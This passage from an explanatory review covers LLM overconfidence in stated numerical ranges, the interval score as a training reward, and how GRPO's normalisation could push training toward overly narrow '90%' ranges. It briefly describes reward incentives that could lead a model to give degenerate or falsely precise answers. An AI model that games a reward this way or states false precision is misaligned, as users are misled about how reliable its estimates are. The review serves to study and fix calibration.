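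*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. Asking for a higher confidence level barely increased how often the ranges contained the correct answer. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the requested level was 90%, and 64% when it was 99%.

*CausalDS* (2026), which tests how well models estimate causal effects from data, found that most ranges that missed the true value were well centred but too narrow. *OpenEstimate* (2025) suggests that models know little in such tasks. Six leading models gave estimates as probability distributions, and these were about as useful as five data points.

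Developers can correct the widths of a model's ranges without training. Epstein and colleagues measured how far the true answers fell outside a model's ranges on questions with known answers, then widened its later ranges by enough to reach the target coverage. After this correction, the model's 99% ranges contained the true answer close to 99% of the time. The method requires known answers to similar questions, and it widens every range by the same amount, whether or not the model knows the subject well.

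None of these studies compares a model before and after RLVR, so they can't show that checkers made the ranges too narrow. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* included two models that don't reason before answering, and their ranges were also far too narrow. More reasoning effort didn't consistently help or hurt.

### The interval score

Rewarding a range only for containing the truth would encourage a model to answer "between zero and a billion". The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well. For a range from $l$ to $u$ that should contain the truth $y$ with probability $1-\alpha$, the score is

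$$S = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, l - y) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(0,\, y - u)$$

Lower scores are better, so a training reward would use $-S$. For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each person by which the true population falls outside the range adds 20 points. The table shows scores for five ranges for the town. The last column gives the average score if every population from 4,000 to 4,500 is equally likely.

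| Stated 90% range | Width | Penalty | Score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 4,025 to 4,475 | 450 | 0 | 450 | 475 |
| 4,300 to 4,350 | 50 | 20 × 83 = 1,660 | 1,710 | 2,300 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 9,000 | 0 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 4,217 to 4,217 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2,544 |

The third range is too narrow and the fourth is too wide to be useful, and both score badly. The last row is a lucky exact guess, which gets a perfect score this time but would do poorly on average. The interval score therefore discourages false precision only over many questions.

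The factor of $2/\alpha$ gives the honest range the best expected score. Raising the upper end by one person adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 20 if the truth is higher. This improves the expected score until the chance of the truth being higher falls to 1 in 20. The same holds at the lower end, so the best range leaves out 5% of the probability on each side and contains the truth 90% of the time. The interval score is therefore a proper scoring rule for ranges, as the Brier score is for stated confidence.

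The score's main weakness is that it depends on the size of the quantity. For a country of 42.17 million people, ranges with the same percentage errors would score 10,000 times as much as for a population of 4,217, so a few questions about large numbers could dominate training. Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the range's ends and of the truth before scoring. The range from 4,000 to 4,500 then scores 0.12, the one from 4,300 to 4,350 scores 0.40, and the one from 1,000 to 10,000 scores 2.30. The equivalent ranges for the country would get the same scores. But logarithms don't work for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as a temperature or a company's profit.

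GRPO's division by the standard deviation also removes the effect of scale, since all the rollouts in a group answer the same question. But it brings back the bias that Bereket and Leskovec found for stated probabilities. Suppose half the rollouts give the honest 90% range, 4,025 to 4,475, and half give 4,100 to 4,400. The honest range has the better average score (475 compared with 700, where lower is better), but the narrower range scores better 63% of the time. After the division, only how often each range wins matters, not by how much. The narrower range therefore gets an average advantage of +0.26, so training would favour a "90%" range that contains the truth 60% of the time. Leaving out the division avoids this bias too.

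### Reinforcement learning with graded rewards

No published reinforcement learning experiment appears to have used the interval score as its reward. *GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to predict how much faster or slower a new version of a program would run on a graphics processor. The model assigned probabilities to eight ordered ranges of speed, called bins, and named the most likely one.

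One reward was 1 if the model named the right bin and 0 otherwise, like an exact-match checker. Another added a Brier score for all eight probabilities, and the third added the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which accounts for distance from the right bin. If the right bin is the fourth, the CRPS penalty is 1/7 when the model puts all its probability on the fifth and 4/7 when it puts it all on the eighth. The Brier penalty is 1 in both cases.

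The table shows changes from the untrained model, which had an ECE of 0.441 and an average error of 0.643 times the reference speed.

| Reward | Change in ECE | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Right bin only | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Right bin and CRPS | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Right bin and Brier score | −0.106 | +0.130 |

With the exact-bin reward, ECE improved slightly, but confidence predicted the size of the error less well. Ideally, average error falls steadily as confidence rises. Khan and colleagues measured the departure from this pattern on a scale from 0 (no departure) to 1. It was 0.22 before training, 0.52 after training with the exact-bin reward alone, and 0.05 with the Brier score added. A reward that treats all misses alike does not train the model to be less confident when it might be far off. But the Brier score also treats nearby and distant bins alike, so it is unclear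 why it worked better than CRPS.

Most reinforcement learning for forecasting trains models to predict whether an event will happen, not how large a quantity will be. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that, when trained with the Brier score, matched the accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. This training teaches a model to state a probability, but not how wide a range to give for a quantity.

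*Training Autoregressive Language Models on Rounded, Bounded, and Censored Numerical Labels* (2026) uses supervised training instead, treating the model's probabilities for successive digits as a distribution over numbers. This method can train on labels that are rounded or known only within limits, and it can use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) when the label is exact. If a model puts all its probability on one number, CRPS equals the absolute error, which is what a graded-error reward uses. An uncertain model gets a better average score by spreading its probability to match its uncertainty, so CRPS rewards it for showing that uncertainty, which graded error can't do.

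### Evidence of false precision after training

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of exact-match training on false precision. Khan and colleagues come closest, but their model chose among fixed bins, so it couldn't vary the number of digits or the width of the range in its answers.

The few observations of how many digits finished models give don't suggest a general rise in false precision. On the materials problem, o1 and GPT-5 gave two significant digits, while the older GPT-4o gave five, and *MaterialFigBENCH* reports that more advanced models within a family tended to give fewer digits. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked models such as GPT-5.1 to forecast Montreal's population in 2027, the models gave ranges without being told to. These models differ in much more than their exposure to checkers, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from checkers.

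A direct test would be to ask one model numerical questions that it can't answer exactly, both before and after RLVR, and compare the number of significant digits in its answers with the size of its errors. If the model wrote "about 4,200" before training and "4,263" after, with no reduction in error, the training would have caused false precision. Repeating the experiment with a checker that accepts answers within a set tolerance would show whether the exact-match requirement was responsible.
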